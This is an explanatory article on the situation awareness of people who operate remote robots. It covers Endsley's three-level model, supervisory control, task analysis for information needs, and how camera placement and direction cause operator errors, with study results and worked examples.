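# Situation awareness of people who operate remote robots: the three-level model and how interfaces cause errors

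## Remote operation and the three levels of situation awareness

Situation awareness is a person's working knowledge of a changing situation: what is present, what it means for the task, and what will probably happen next. Fighter crews used the term before psychologists did, and researchers later used it to study cockpits, air traffic control, power plants and operating theatres. It matters particularly for people who operate robots from a distance, because they cannot look up from the screen and see the robot's surroundings for themselves. The operator, meaning the person who controls, supervises or advises the robot, may be driving a small tracked machine through a collapsed building, or sitting in an office while several delivery robots navigate a campus on their own. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) lists campuses, hospitals, warehouses and search areas among the places where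 fleets of robots now work. Each robot runs mostly by itself, but people still supervise it and step in when something goes wrong. One person often watches several robots through camera feeds shown side by side on one screen.

### What reaches the operator

Someone standing next to a robot can easily hear a wheel spin, notice a dog coming up behind the machine, and see which way its camera is turned. A remote operator gets this information only if a sensor registers it and the interface displays it. Sheridan (1989), whose definitions much of the field still uses, described teleoperation as extending a person's sensing and manipulation through a communication link to artificial sensors and actuators (devices such as motors, brakes and grippers).

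When someone operates a road vehicle remotely, software processes both the sensor data they see and the commands they send. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The sensors produce too much data to send as it is, so software on the vehicle encodes it, and may first stitch several camera views into one. A wireless network carries the result to the control centre, where software at the operator's workplace decodes it, may alter it again to make it easier to use, and passes it to the monitors. To send a command, the operator clicks a few waypoints, the software joins them into a path, and the vehicle translates the path into something its own systems can process.

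Each of these steps can drop information or delay it. Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova (2013), in *Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots*, point out that limited bandwidth often severely constrains operators even when the sensors are good enough to support awareness. Latency is the delay between an event and its appearance on the screen, or between a command and its execution. Even a small lag can make control unstable, because the operator corrects an error that the robot has already corrected, and the robot swings back and forth. Displays also cannot supply facts that the robot never measured. Goodrich and colleagues call a robot "under-sensed" when it cannot measure, say, the exact angle of a joint or the pressure on a limb, which people know about their own bodies without looking.

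Because of this dependence, *Real-time Photorealistic Mapping for Situational Awareness in Robot Teleoperation* (2025) proposes judging an operator's awareness by how well the map viewer performs. The paper concerns systems that map an unknown place while the robot explores it, and it treats the viewer as the only point of contact between operator and robot. That premise is sound, and the viewer does limit what an operator can learn about the site. But the proposal goes too far, because a tired or distracted operator can miss what even a perfect viewer shows.

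### From teleoperation to supervisory control

How much the operator has to know, and how fast, depends on how the work is divided between person and robot. At one extreme, the operator does all the driving. Sheridan's 1992 definition, quoted by Goodrich and colleagues, describes teleoperation as "direct and continuous control" of the robot. Shi and colleagues instead treat "teleoperation" and "remote operation" as synonyms that cover every kind of help from a distance, and they warn that a "teleoperator" is a person in writing about road vehicles and a machine in robotics. Sheridan's narrower sense is more useful for questions of awareness, because moment-by-moment control makes demands on the operator that occasional advice does not. Continuous remote control of a road vehicle is usually called remote driving.

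Supervisory control lies towards the other end. The robot carries out tasks by itself while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, compares this to a manager working with office staff. The manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and later summarize the results. How involved the manager has to get depends on how capable the staff are.

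Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish a strict sense of supervisory control from a broad one. In the strict sense, the supervisor sets starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments, and receives information from a computer that itself closes a control loop by sensing the effects of its own actions and correcting them. In the broad sense, the computer only has to turn data into an integrated display, or a general command into detailed movements, and no feedback is required. For example, a robot with a closed loop that is commanded to advance two metres measures how far it has gone and makes up for wheel slip. A robot without one turns its wheels the number of times that should give two metres, and on wet leaves it may cover only one. Sheridan and Hennessy write that the supervisor "always sees and acts through the computer", so he or she may be unable to tell which kind of robot it is. If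 the robot covers one metre but the interface moves its symbol on the map by the commanded two, the symbol is a metre off and nothing on the screen looks wrong.

The supervisor repeats five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. While monitoring, the supervisor makes small adjustments at short intervals. After intervening, the supervisor usually goes back to give new instructions, while lessons change the plans only over much longer periods. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the closing doors. Most of the time the attendant leaves the doors alone. Supervision is typically intermittent like this, and it involves more thinking than skilled movement. Much of its economic appeal is that one person can supervise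 many machines.

Sheridan and Hennessy accept that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex, semi-autonomous system. Ideally, they write, the system would provide only the information that a particular decision needs, in the most understandable form, and would alert the supervisor to conditions such as failures. It would also suggest courses of action, or at least lay out the likely results of the alternatives. Limiting the information in this way is hard because someone has to work out beforehand which decisions the supervisor will face.

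Between the two ends, mobile robots commonly offer several autonomy modes, which divide control differently between operator and robot. Four modes are common. In teleoperation mode, the robot does only what the controls command, so it will hit a wall if the operator steers it into one. In safe mode, the operator still drives, but the robot stops itself before an obstacle. In shared mode, the robot finds its own way around obstacles, while the operator gives it a general direction or occasionally corrects it. In autonomous mode, the operator sets a destination or task, and the robot plans and carries out the movements. The names and exact boundaries of the modes differ between manufacturers, but in every case the same push on a joystick has different results in different modes, so the operator has to know which mode is active to understand what the robot does next.

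Road vehicles can also be operated through remote assistance, in which a distant person gives advice or answers to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. Shi and colleagues distinguish this from remote driving by where the operator's input enters the vehicle's processing, which they divide into sensing, planning and acting, rather than by whether the operator uses a mouse or a steering wheel. The person is driving if the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators, and assisting if the vehicle uses it only to sense or plan. In their example, a vehicle has stopped before a dark patch on the road that its software cannot interpret. The operator turns a steering wheel as if to go round the patch, or holds it straight as if to drive over it, but the vehicle uses this input only as evidence of what the patch is, so turning the wheel does not steer the vehicle. An operator who did not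 know this would badly misunderstand the effect of their own steering.

### Endsley's definition

Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer, gave the first formal definition of situation awareness in 1988 and published the full model in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). By her definition, people have situation awareness when they perceive what is around them "within a volume of time and space", comprehend what it means, and can project its state in the near future. Researchers still use these three levels as a framework for studying people who work with robots.

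Level 1, perception, means detecting the relevant elements and their current status, attributes and movement. A remote operator at this level has noticed that the battery reads 18 per cent, that there is a post on the left of the picture, and that the speed is zero. The operator does not have to notice irrelevant details, such as every leaf on the pavement.

At Level 2, comprehension, the operator combines these elements and understands what they mean for his or her goals. For example, the operator may see that the battery is at 18 per cent. To understand that this charge will not cover the remaining distance and the return trip, he or she must combine the reading with the route, the load and what he or she knows about the robot's power consumption.

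Level 3, projection, is the ability to predict what the elements will do next. The operator uses Levels 1 and 2 to predict, for example, that the cyclist now behind the parked van will reach the crossing in a few seconds, and that the robot will start to move as soon as its sensors detect a clear road. The useful length of the "near future" depends on how quickly things change and how long a response takes. An operator may have minutes to think when controlling a robot in a sewer pipe, but has only a second or two with a vehicle in traffic.

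For remote operation, *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence for Navigation* describes the third level as anticipating what may happen after the next command. This 2026 study also specifies what awareness involves in navigation and inspection: judging clearance, keeping track of the route, finding targets, and relating each camera view to the robot's body. Remote operators have to do this last task continually, whereas people on site hardly have to do it because they always know where their own head is pointing.

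### How awareness forms, and how it differs from a decision

In Endsley's model, awareness is limited first by attention, since a person can take in only a small part of what the screens show. Goals direct some of that attention, as when an operator who wants to cross a road looks for traffic. Striking events, such as a flashing warning light, capture some of it too. People alternate between the two, and they need both to finish the task without missing unexpected events. Zhou and colleagues draw on earlier research that predicts a supervisor's shifts of attention from four factors: how visually distinctive an area of the display is, how likely an event is there, how valuable it is to look there, and how much effort the shift takes. A robot that is stuck and motionless is not very distinctive, though it may need help the most.

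In their own experiment, Zhou and colleagues tracked participants' eyes as they watched videos of two robots working at the same time, each with three camera views. Eye tracking shows where people look but not why, so the researchers then had participants replay selected moments and explain why they had switched views. Eye tracking also cannot prove that people understood what they looked at. Some patterns recurred across participants, and others varied by person and scenario. Because participants were watching recordings, the results are much more informative about what draws the eye than about what a busy supervisor would miss.

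The information an operator attends to has to fit into working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. New readings, comparisons between them and predictions all share this limited space. An operator who has to remember that he turned the camera to the left half a minute ago has less room for other information, and may forget the camera's direction when an alarm sounds. Experienced operators get round much of this limit with mental models, which are their understanding of how the robot works, held in long-term memory. A mental model lets an operator recognise a whole pattern at once. An expert who sees a high motor current, no speed and a slight tilt recognises that the robot is caught on a kerb and knows roughly what will happen if it pushes harder, while a novice sees only three separate readings.

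Mental models also shape what people look for and how they interpret it, so a wrong model causes errors at every level of situation awareness. An operator who learned on a robot that centres its camera automatically will assume that a different robot's camera is facing forward, even when it isn't.

IEEE's *Situational Awareness* describes the levels as successive steps, in which a misread sensor value leads to a wrong understanding and then to a flawed projection. This is how errors spread, but people don't have to go through perception, understanding and prediction in that order, as Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* points out. An operator who understands that the robot is waiting for a gap in the traffic will look for the next gap, so comprehension directs perception. Before seeing a similar crossing, the operator may also correctly expect the robot to wait there. The levels rank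 how much a person has made of the information, and a person with some understanding and a missing reading can be better off than one who has every reading but doesn't understand what they mean together. Critics have attacked the model on this and other grounds, and Endsley, in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, answered that the criticisms misread it.

In this model, awareness is a state of knowledge, separate from deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. An operator may understand that a car is coming and still send the robot across because the delivery is late or the company rewards speed. Another may not know the car is there but avoid a collision by waiting for an unrelated reason. Performance therefore doesn't prove whether awareness was good or poor, so researchers test the two separately. The steps form a loop because each action changes the situation,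 and the operator has to perceive the result before their awareness is current again. In remote operation, latency makes this loop take longer.

### What the operator has to be aware of

The three levels describe how well someone knows a situation but do not specify what the situation includes, which causes problems when people work with robots. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC*, a 2026 comparison of augmented-reality and mobile interfaces, notes that earlier studies of augmented reality mostly used coarse measures of awareness. Their results do not show whether the graphics helped people understand the whole scene or only helped them keep track of the robot.

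*Awareness in Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), by Jill Drury, Jean Scholtz and Holly Yanco, defines the human's awareness of robots as an understanding of their identities, locations, activities, status and surroundings, and of how certain that knowledge is. The paper adds awareness of the overall mission, which covers what the people and robots are jointly trying to achieve and how far they have got. Identity matters when there is more than one robot, since an operator can send a sensible command to the wrong one. Activity is what the robot is doing, such as waiting, turning or following a route. Status is its condition and settings, including the battery, any faults, the autonomy mode and the positions of its movable parts.

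Camera direction belongs under status because it is part of the robot's configuration, but it also affects the operator's awareness of the surroundings. The operator judges where an object is from its position in the video image and the direction they assume the camera is facing. If that assumption is wrong, the operator can see the object clearly, identify it correctly and still think it is on the wrong side of the robot.

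An invented case shows how the levels and the list fit together. A delivery robot carrying a hot meal is travelling along a pavement in shared mode. It stops at the kerb of a side road and alerts its operator, who is responsible for four robots. The operator had earlier turned the robot's camera left to look at a parked van, and the camera still points that way. Each cell of the table contains a question the operator should be able to answer before letting the robot continue.

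| Object of awareness | Level 1: perception | Level 2: comprehension | Level 3: projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | At which corner is the robot standing? | Does its route cross the road here? | Where will the robot be when the next car reaches the corner? |
| Surroundings | What is within two metres of the robot? | Does any of it block the way across? | Will the approaching car arrive before the robot has cleared the road? |
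| Activity | Is the robot moving? | Why has it stopped? | What will it do if nobody answers the alert? |
| Status | Which way does the camera point, relative to the robot's front? | Does the picture show the road that the robot is about to enter? | Will the camera turn back to the front when the robot sets off? |

A robot that must travel seven metres to clear the road at 1.4 metres per second needs 5 seconds. If the screen shows a car 60 metres away, approaching at 10 metres per second, the car appears to be 6 seconds away and the robot seems to have a second to spare. But if the picture is 0.3 seconds old, the operator takes 0.5 seconds to press the button, and the command takes another 0.3 seconds to arrive, the delays total 1.1 seconds. The car then reaches the crossing 0.1 seconds before the robot is out of its way. An operator who perceived the car and understood the danger would still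 misjudge the crossing by treating the picture as current.

The camera can also cause other wrong answers when the operator is not in a hurry. When it is turned left, it shows empty pavement beside the robot. An operator who mistakes this for the view ahead concludes that the way is clear and that the robot has stopped for no reason, so overriding the stop seems helpful. The mistake about the camera's direction belongs to a single cell, Level 1 of status, but it leads to wrong answers about the surroundings and the reason for the stop. The operator has no reason to doubt these answers because they agree with each other.

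The operator also needs to know how certain the information in each cell is. A map may draw the robot as a sharp dot on the near kerb when the position estimate is good only to within five metres, which on a narrow side road could put it on either side. The operator needs to know that margin as well as the position. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that operators act on how trustworthy they believe a system to be, however reliable it really is, and gave as a typical question whether one can trust the warning indicators. An operator who believes a poor position estimate will release the robot too readily, while one who doubts a good estimate will spend time checking it as three other robots wait. The operator needs to know the mission to judge how much that time matters. A meal that arrives two minutes late is a small loss, and an operator who keeps this in mind can take the time to turn the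 camera to the front and look before answering the alert.

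## Listing what the operator needs to know

The questions in the delivery-robot example came from an invented case. Anyone specifying a real operator's station needs a firmer basis for the list, and can start by watching operators at work. Anything the operators stop to find out is something they could not pick up from the interface while driving.

### How operators spend their time

Yanco and Drury (2004), in *Where am I?*, ran usability tests with urban search-and-rescue robots and measured the operators' awareness directly and indirectly. Operators spent an average of 30 per cent of their time solely on working out the robot's situation. Drury, Keyes and Yanco point out in *LASSOing HRI* that operators stopped everything else to do this, even when their search time was limited. Even so, they knew less about the space behind the robot than about the space in front of it or beside it, and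 they did not use the system's automatically generated maps.

In a study published in 2004, researchers at a rescue drill in Miami recorded the robot's camera view during five operator deployments, which averaged less than 15 minutes, and sorted the operators' statements by subject. The robot stood still for 49 per cent of the time. About half of the statements concerned Level 1 or Level 2 awareness. Only 16 per cent described the state of the surroundings or related what the operators saw to what they already knew, although a search depends on this.

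The researchers had not yet matched the Miami operators' statements to the robot's movements, so we do not know whether the operators stopped in order to look. A robot also stands still while its operator talks to a teammate or waits for an order. Counting statements misses whatever an operator notices without comment. The 30 per cent figure leaves out any awareness that operators gained while driving, so the full effort was probably larger. We cannot tell from either number whether the operators reached the right conclusions, or how much time a better display would have saved them, and both numbers come from robots used more than twenty years ago. Still, finding things out was a large part of these operators' work, and a station designed only around the driving controls would not support it.

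The two kinds of work also compete for the operator's attention. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022), a report on a field exercise, notes that operators had to build awareness while controlling a robot with a complicated arm. The team sent in a second robot, which gave the operator another viewpoint. In the experiment by Drury, Keyes and Yanco, one rescue expert said "I'm just trying to navigate" and admitted to having lost track of the search for victims.

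### From goals to information

Time measurements show how hard operators work to gain awareness, but not which facts they need. Endsley's *Determining SA Requirements* describes goal-directed task analysis, which identifies those facts by working backwards from what the operator is trying to achieve.

The analyst first interviews people who know the job, asking about their goals rather than the buttons they press, and organizes the answers into a tree of goals and subgoals. For a rescue robot, the main goal might be to find all survivors in a building, with subgoals such as searching each room and keeping the robot able to move. Under each subgoal, the analyst writes the decisions the operator has to make as questions. For each question, the analyst identifies what the operator must understand to answer it (Level 2), which readings that understanding requires (Level 1), and what the operator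 must be able to predict (Level 3). Experts then check the result, preferably including some who were not in the first interviews.

The analyst should ask experts what they would ideally know, even if no sensor yet measures it. If the analyst asks which parts of the present display they use, the list will reproduce that display, including its gaps. Operators also don't work through the tree in a fixed order. An operator may stop searching a room because the battery is failing and return to it later, so the information for both goals has to be available.

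Researchers have also used the method outside robotics, as Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin (2021) did in *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking*. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, applied it to a swarm of 20 simulated robots that search for a target while a person marks dangerous areas on a tablet. They identified six groups of information the person needs: the positions of the target and the working robots, the robots' movement and spacing, progress over time, the changing hazards, robots lost and robots trapped. They used these groups to design the tablet display, and tested 31 participants with questions based on what the task required, not simply on what was on the screen.

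### Can the robot pass through this gap?

Suppose a rescue robot can reach the next room only through a passage between two fallen slabs. The robot is 55 cm wide and 80 cm long, and the passage is 70 cm wide and somewhat longer than the robot. The operator has to decide whether the robot can get through.

If the robot drives straight, it has 15 cm to spare. But tracks slip on dust and rubble, and a slip can turn the robot. A robot of width *w* and length *l* that stands at an angle θ to the passage takes up *w* cos θ + *l* sin θ of the passage's width. At 10 degrees the robot takes up 68 cm, which leaves 2 cm. If the range sensor is accurate only to within 5 cm, the passage may be as narrow as 65 cm, in which case a robot that turns by 10 degrees will jam. So the operator needs to know the sensor's margin of error and roughly how far the tracks are likely to slip, as well as the two widths.

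The camera's direction matters because the operator usually finds the gap in the video. With the camera turned 30 degrees to the left, a gap two metres away in the middle of the picture is one metre to the left of the robot's path, so an operator who drives straight ahead will hit a slab. The autonomy mode also matters. If safe mode keeps 10 cm clear on each side, the robot needs 75 cm and will stop in front of a passage it could physically fit through. This happened to a participant in *LASSOing HRI* who did not realise safe mode was on.

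The table compares these needs with a common kind of display, which has live video, a map and a line of status text.

| What the operator needs to know | Level | Data required | On the common display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width and length of the robot, with its load | 1 | Specification, size of the load | Left out |
| Width of the gap, with the margin of error | 1 | Range readings, sensor accuracy | Left out, except as a rough opening on the map |
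| Angle between robot and passage | 1 | Robot's heading, map | Roughly visible on the map |
| Camera direction relative to the robot's front | 1 | Camera's pan and tilt angles | Often left out |
| Active autonomy mode | 1 | Setting in the control software | Present, as a word |
| Whether the robot fits, and with how much room | 2 | Both widths, the length and the angle | Left out |
| Whether the mode will let it enter | 2 | Clearance that the mode keeps | Left out |
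| How far it is likely to slip or turn | 3 | Track rotation compared with measured movement, slope, surface | Left out |
| Whether it can back out if it gets stuck | 3 | View and range readings behind the robot | Left out unless there is a rear camera |

Most of the missing items are at Levels 2 and 3. The display supplies some readings, and the operator has to compare them from memory while steering. Adding a gauge for every row would crowd the screen. If the map is accurate, software can draw the robot's outline on it to scale so that the operator sees the sizes, the angle and the spare room together. The last row is easy to forget because it isn't needed to enter the passage. It concerns the area behind the robot, which Yanco and Drury's operators knew least about.

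### Other robots and other roles

*Situation Awareness in the Control of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Riley, Murphy and Endsley, 2006) lists much the same general needs as the 2003 definition by Drury, Scholtz and Yanco. In *A Decomposition of UAV-Related Situation Awareness*, Drury, Riek and Rackliffe (2006) found such a list too coarse for unmanned aircraft. They watched and interviewed operators, and also flew four small aircraft of their own.

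In their analysis, the operator has to know the aircraft's position in three dimensions, relative to points on the ground, other aircraft, terrain and any targets. Its distance from home, for example, determines how much battery is available for a detour. They list weather separately because it can force a change of course or an immediate landing. The operator also needs to know what the aircraft's software will do in given conditions, such as flying home when it loses contact with the ground station. Prediction matters more than it does for ground robots. The robots in Miami stood still about half the time, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop while its operator works out where it is.

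Drury and colleagues applied the list to notes from a ten-day course in which seven US Air Force trainees learned to fly the Desert Hawk, a foam aircraft weighing about three kilograms. The researchers described ten kinds of incident and identified what awareness was missing in each. Three were crashes involving wind or other weather. In a fourth crash, a control surface stuck and the pilot did not know how the autopilot would handle it. One trainee chose a landing zone on top of a building after zooming in so far that the map became a blur of pixels. Trainees also had trouble with a sensor that used a mirror, which reversed the effect of the camera controls. The researchers recommended adding at least wind speed to the interface, along with a better picture of where the aircraft was relative to other things, though they accepted that more information would not have prevented every problem.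 These recommendations were a reasonable use of the incidents, but the researchers examined only occasions when something went wrong, so they could not tell how often pilots lacked the same information and flew safely.

What people need to know also depends on their role. An air traffic controller needs an uncrewed aircraft's identity, present and predicted position and local weather as fully as its operator does, but needs to know about its health mainly when the aircraft has to make an emergency landing. The pilot of a crewed aircraft nearby needs to know its position only when a collision is possible. Similarly, the remote driver of a road vehicle needs to know its speed, its position in the lane and the latency at every moment. A person giving remote assistance can often do without these, but has to know what the vehicle cannot determine with confidence and what it will do with the answer.

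When several operators work together, each also needs to know about the others' robots. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) describes a display based on three requirements from people who work in the nuclear sector. The whole team should have access to the information, status readings for a particular job should not distract operators, and operators should have more views than a single camera gives. Eight pairs of participants tried the display in a simulation of the Zwentendorf nuclear plant in Austria. In each pair, one person flew a drone with a radiation sensor and the other drove a ground robot with an arm. The drone had to stay near the ground robot to keep its communication link, so each operator had a reason to know where the other's robot was.

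When the researchers paused the task to ask about the situation, pairs who sat together with the shared display got 91.1 per cent of the answers right. With separate displays they got 69.3 per cent, although they sat together and could talk. They also took longer, 385 seconds instead of 293, and had 3.3 collisions per trial instead of 0.9. Pairs who had the shared display but sat apart scored 80.0 per cent. The shared display added both the partner's camera picture and three fixed camera views, so the experiment can't separate the value of knowing about the partner's robot from the value of having more cameras. The participants were also not professional operators, and the robots were simulated.

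### What the list misses

Interviews bring out the goals that experts know they have and the decisions they remember making, so they are likely to miss needs that arise in unfamiliar circumstances. During the Desert Hawk course, two crews flew at the same time at night, with an interface that displayed one aircraft at a time. To avoid a collision, they shouted questions and ran back and forth between their control stations. A complete analysis of how to fly one aircraft could still omit the need to know where other aircraft are.

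For some jobs there are hardly any experts to ask. *Analyzing the remote operation task* describes remote operation of automated vehicles as a new profession whose requirements are not yet fully known. It proposes working out the skills and knowledge an operator needs from the demands of the operating environment. Another approach is to collect situations instead of goals. For *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, researchers interviewed 13 safety experts at the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham and compiled 105 scenarios. These experts know their site's hazards even if they have never operated a vehicle remotely, but they too can describe only what they have seen or can imagine.

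Analysts can also check their list against other people's. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into 21 subcategories. An analyst whose list has nothing under failure recovery, for example, has probably overlooked something. When the researchers tried the scheme on 448 further requirements, they could place 412. That is good coverage of what other engineers have written down, but the 36 that didn't fit show that even a list compiled from many sources is incomplete.

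An omission from the list is hard to discover if the designers use the same list for the display and the awareness test, as Wattearachchi and colleagues did. The forgotten item is absent from both, so operators can score well without knowing about that item. Trials should therefore include some events that nobody used to draw up the list. The station should also let operators investigate things its designers did not foresee, for example with a camera they can point anywhere and a direct line to someone on site. In Miami, operators made up for some of what they could not see by talking to their teammates.

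## Placing cameras and showing where they point

An operator whose camera can point anywhere has to keep track of where it points. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, one operator lost track and drove the robot out of the arena.

### A camera left pointing sideways

In these competitions, teams send robots through a mock disaster site to find dummies that stand in for victims. Yanco and Drury's *Rescuing Interfaces* reports on three years of research at one such series, the AAAI Robot Rescue Competition, which began in 2000. The operator in the 2002 case turned the robot's camera 90 degrees to the left to identify a victim, then drove on without re-centring it, believing that it faced forward. The robot left the arena, travelled towards the crowd and hit a wall. Nothing on the interface reminded the operator that the camera was off-centre.

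The error began at Level 1, because the operator did not perceive the angle between the camera and the robot's front. At Level 2, the operator mistook the view to the robot's left for the view ahead, and so misunderstood where the obstacles were and which way the robot was heading. At Level 3, the operator expected a forward command to move the robot into the space on the screen, but it moved the robot into space outside the picture. The reasoning at Levels 2 and 3 was sound, because the same picture from a forward-facing camera would have justified the same command.

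The operator had turned the camera on purpose and then forgot. The delivery robot described earlier had the same fault, but it was standing at a kerb, so its operator still had time to check before the robot moved and the error began to grow with distance.

### How far the robot strays

Suppose the camera points at an angle θ to the robot's front and the robot drives *d* metres in a straight line. Relative to the camera's line of sight, the robot moves *d* sin θ sideways and *d* cos θ forwards. The table gives both distances for a drive of five metres.

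| Camera angle | Sideways movement | Movement along the line of sight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 0.4 m | 5.0 m |
| 10 degrees | 0.9 m | 4.9 m |
| 20 degrees | 1.7 m | 4.7 m |
| 45 degrees | 3.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 90 degrees | 5.0 m | 0 m |

With the camera 20 degrees off-centre, the robot moves forward almost as far as expected but ends up 1.7 metres to the side of whatever was in the middle of the picture. If the camera points left, the robot passes to the right of that object. Much smaller angles matter in tight places. The rescue robot in the previous section had 7.5 cm to spare on each side of a passage. If its operator lined up the passage in the picture from two metres away and drove straight, a camera just over 2 degrees off-centre would make the robot hit a slab.

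Most operators correct their steering as they go, which changes the path. If the camera points 20 degrees away from the robot's direction of travel, an operator who keeps an object in the middle of the picture will still reach it, but along a curve. A robot that starts five metres away strays up to 0.66 metres from the straight line, over ground that was never in the middle of the picture. If the camera is 90 degrees off, the robot circles the object without getting closer.

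An operator who wrongly believes the camera faces forward won't discover the mistake by turning the robot. When the robot turns right, the picture slides left at the same rate whichever way the camera points. Driving forward does look different, but the operator can misread the difference. If the camera points left, the scene slides left across the screen as the robot advances, much as it would if the robot were veering right. An attentive operator could tell the two apart, because near things slide faster than far ones when the robot drives past them. An operator who is sure the camera faces forward is more likely to assume that a track is slipping and steer left to correct it.

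### What a forward-facing camera hides

Even a camera that faces forward shows only part of the robot's surroundings. *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks, 2007) repeats a common comparison of this view to looking through a soda straw or a keyhole, and notes that the narrow view makes it hard to tell how close the robot is to obstacles. Researchers call this loss of surrounding context the keyhole effect.

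If a camera at the front of the robot has a 60-degree field of view, a post 40 cm to the left of the robot's centre line disappears from the picture when it is still about 70 cm ahead. The operator has to remember the post while the robot covers those 70 cm and then its own length. If the operator turns right too early, the robot's left rear corner swings outwards and hits the post.

Obstacles hide less of the floor when the camera is mounted higher. If the lens is 25 cm above the floor, a 15-cm brick one metre away hides the 1.5 metres of floor behind it, and the operator could miss a hole there. Raising the lens to 60 cm shrinks the hidden strip to about 33 cm. However, a tall mast can catch on low ceilings and makes the robot easier to tip over.

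Camera height also affects how operators judge distance. On level ground, an object that appears 5 degrees below the horizon is 2.9 metres away if the camera is 25 cm above the floor, but 11.4 metres away if the camera is a metre up. People used to seeing from standing height can therefore badly overestimate distances when they look through a low camera. Misjudging distance also makes operators misjudge size. If a 70-cm gap is two metres away but the operator thinks it is 2.5 metres away, it will seem about 88 cm wide, and the operator may send in a robot that barely fits.

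If a robot has only a forward-facing camera, its operator cannot see behind it when it has to reverse because it cannot turn around.

### Slopes that look level

A camera fixed to the robot's body tilts with it. If the robot leans 20 degrees to the left on a side slope, the ground still runs straight across the bottom of the picture and looks level. A door frame would show the slope in a building, but in rubble there may be nothing upright to compare with.

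*Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue* (Scholtz, Young and colleagues, 2004) describes robot operators at RoboCup 2003, a robotics competition in Padua, Italy. Operators had to estimate how steep a ramp was from subtle cues in the video, which took a lot of mental effort. Some robots ended up on their sides, reared up on their back wheels or got parts wedged under platforms. The researchers recommended indicators for pitch (tilt forwards or backwards), roll (tilt to the side) and how well the wheels or tracks were gripping.

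A gauge reading is useful only if the operator knows which values are dangerous. A robot standing still tips sideways when the tangent of its roll angle exceeds half its width divided by the height of its centre of mass. For a robot 55 cm wide with its centre of mass 30 cm above the ground, the limit is about 43 degrees. If the operator raises the robot's arm and the centre of mass rises to 40 cm, the limit falls to about 35 degrees. An indicator that shows the remaining margin gives the operator comprehension (Level 2) directly, while one that shows only the roll angle leaves the operator to work out the limit.

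Pitch can also make operators misjudge distance. If the robot's nose rises by 2 degrees, the object that was 5 degrees below the middle of the picture moves to 7 degrees below it. An operator who assumes level ground will then judge the object to be 2.0 metres away instead of 2.9.

Designers can show the robot's tilt in the camera picture itself instead of adding a gauge. In a gravity-referenced view, software rotates the picture so that up on the screen is up in the world. The ground then looks as steep as it is, and any visible part of the robot appears tilted when the robot is tilted. This requires a sensor for the direction of gravity, and the rotation cuts off the corners of the picture. It also interferes with any cue that depends on the picture moving with the robot, so operators who switch between levelled and ordinary views have to know which one they are seeing.

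### Three teams at RoboCup

Scholtz and colleagues analysed the semifinal and final runs of the three best teams, 12 runs in all. They looked for situations in which a robot could damage itself, a victim or the surroundings, and counted those with bad outcomes. They report 52 incidents in the text, but the entries in their table add up to 53.

| Type of incident | Team A | Team B | Team C | Total |
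|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumping, sliding or slipping in tight places | 4 | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| Getting stuck or held up by an obstacle | 6 | 9 | 11 | 26 |
| Robot unstable, overturned or damaged | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 15 | 12 | 26 | 53 |

The researchers traced every incident to the operator's poor awareness of the robot, but their scheme offered few alternatives. Its categories for awareness among several people and among robots could not apply, because each team had one operator and the robots did not work together. It also had no category for incidents in which a good operator had an unsuitable robot. Two people searched the recordings for incidents, and each missed some that the other found, so the counts are approximate. They still show that skilled teams in the late rounds of a competition repeatedly got into trouble close to the robot, and never because they lost their way in the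 arena, which was small.

The three robots had very different cameras. Team A's operator wore goggles and turned his head to control whichever of three cameras was in use. Two were mounted low at the front and rear, and a higher one could look down at the robot's front wheels, which he repeatedly used as a reference to get through very tight spaces. Team B's robot had a movable camera mounted fairly high, and a fixed one above it that looked straight down on the robot and several inches of ground around it. Team B had the plainest interface of the three and only one incident in tight places. Team C's robot had a camera that saw in all directions at once, and its operator had the most incidents.

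The wider view evidently did not make up for showing the surroundings poorly. A 360-degree picture can be of little use for judging whether a wheel will clear a brick, whereas Teams A and B could see the brick together with the wheel, or at least the robot's edge. Camera views may not be the only reason for the difference, because each team drove its own robot and Team B's was also very good at crossing rough ground. Still, a view that includes part of the robot gives the operator a scale, and it avoids the distance and size errors described above because the operator compares two things in the same place.

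Seeing the robot's body also helps when something is caught in it. Operators at RoboCup often realized the robot was stuck only because the picture stopped changing while they were commanding it to move, or because they heard the motors racing. Many could not tell what was holding the robot. Scholtz and colleagues therefore recommended that operators be able to inspect the robot's body. A movable camera allows this only if it is mounted with a view of the wheels.

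### Fixed and independent cameras

Fixing the camera to the front of the robot would have prevented the 2002 accident, because the operator would always have known where the camera pointed. But with a fixed camera, the operator has to turn the whole robot to look around. In *Robotic Camera Control for Remote Exploration*, Hughes and Lewis point out that this uses energy and makes the robot more likely to get stuck, and that the operator can drive past something without it ever coming into view.

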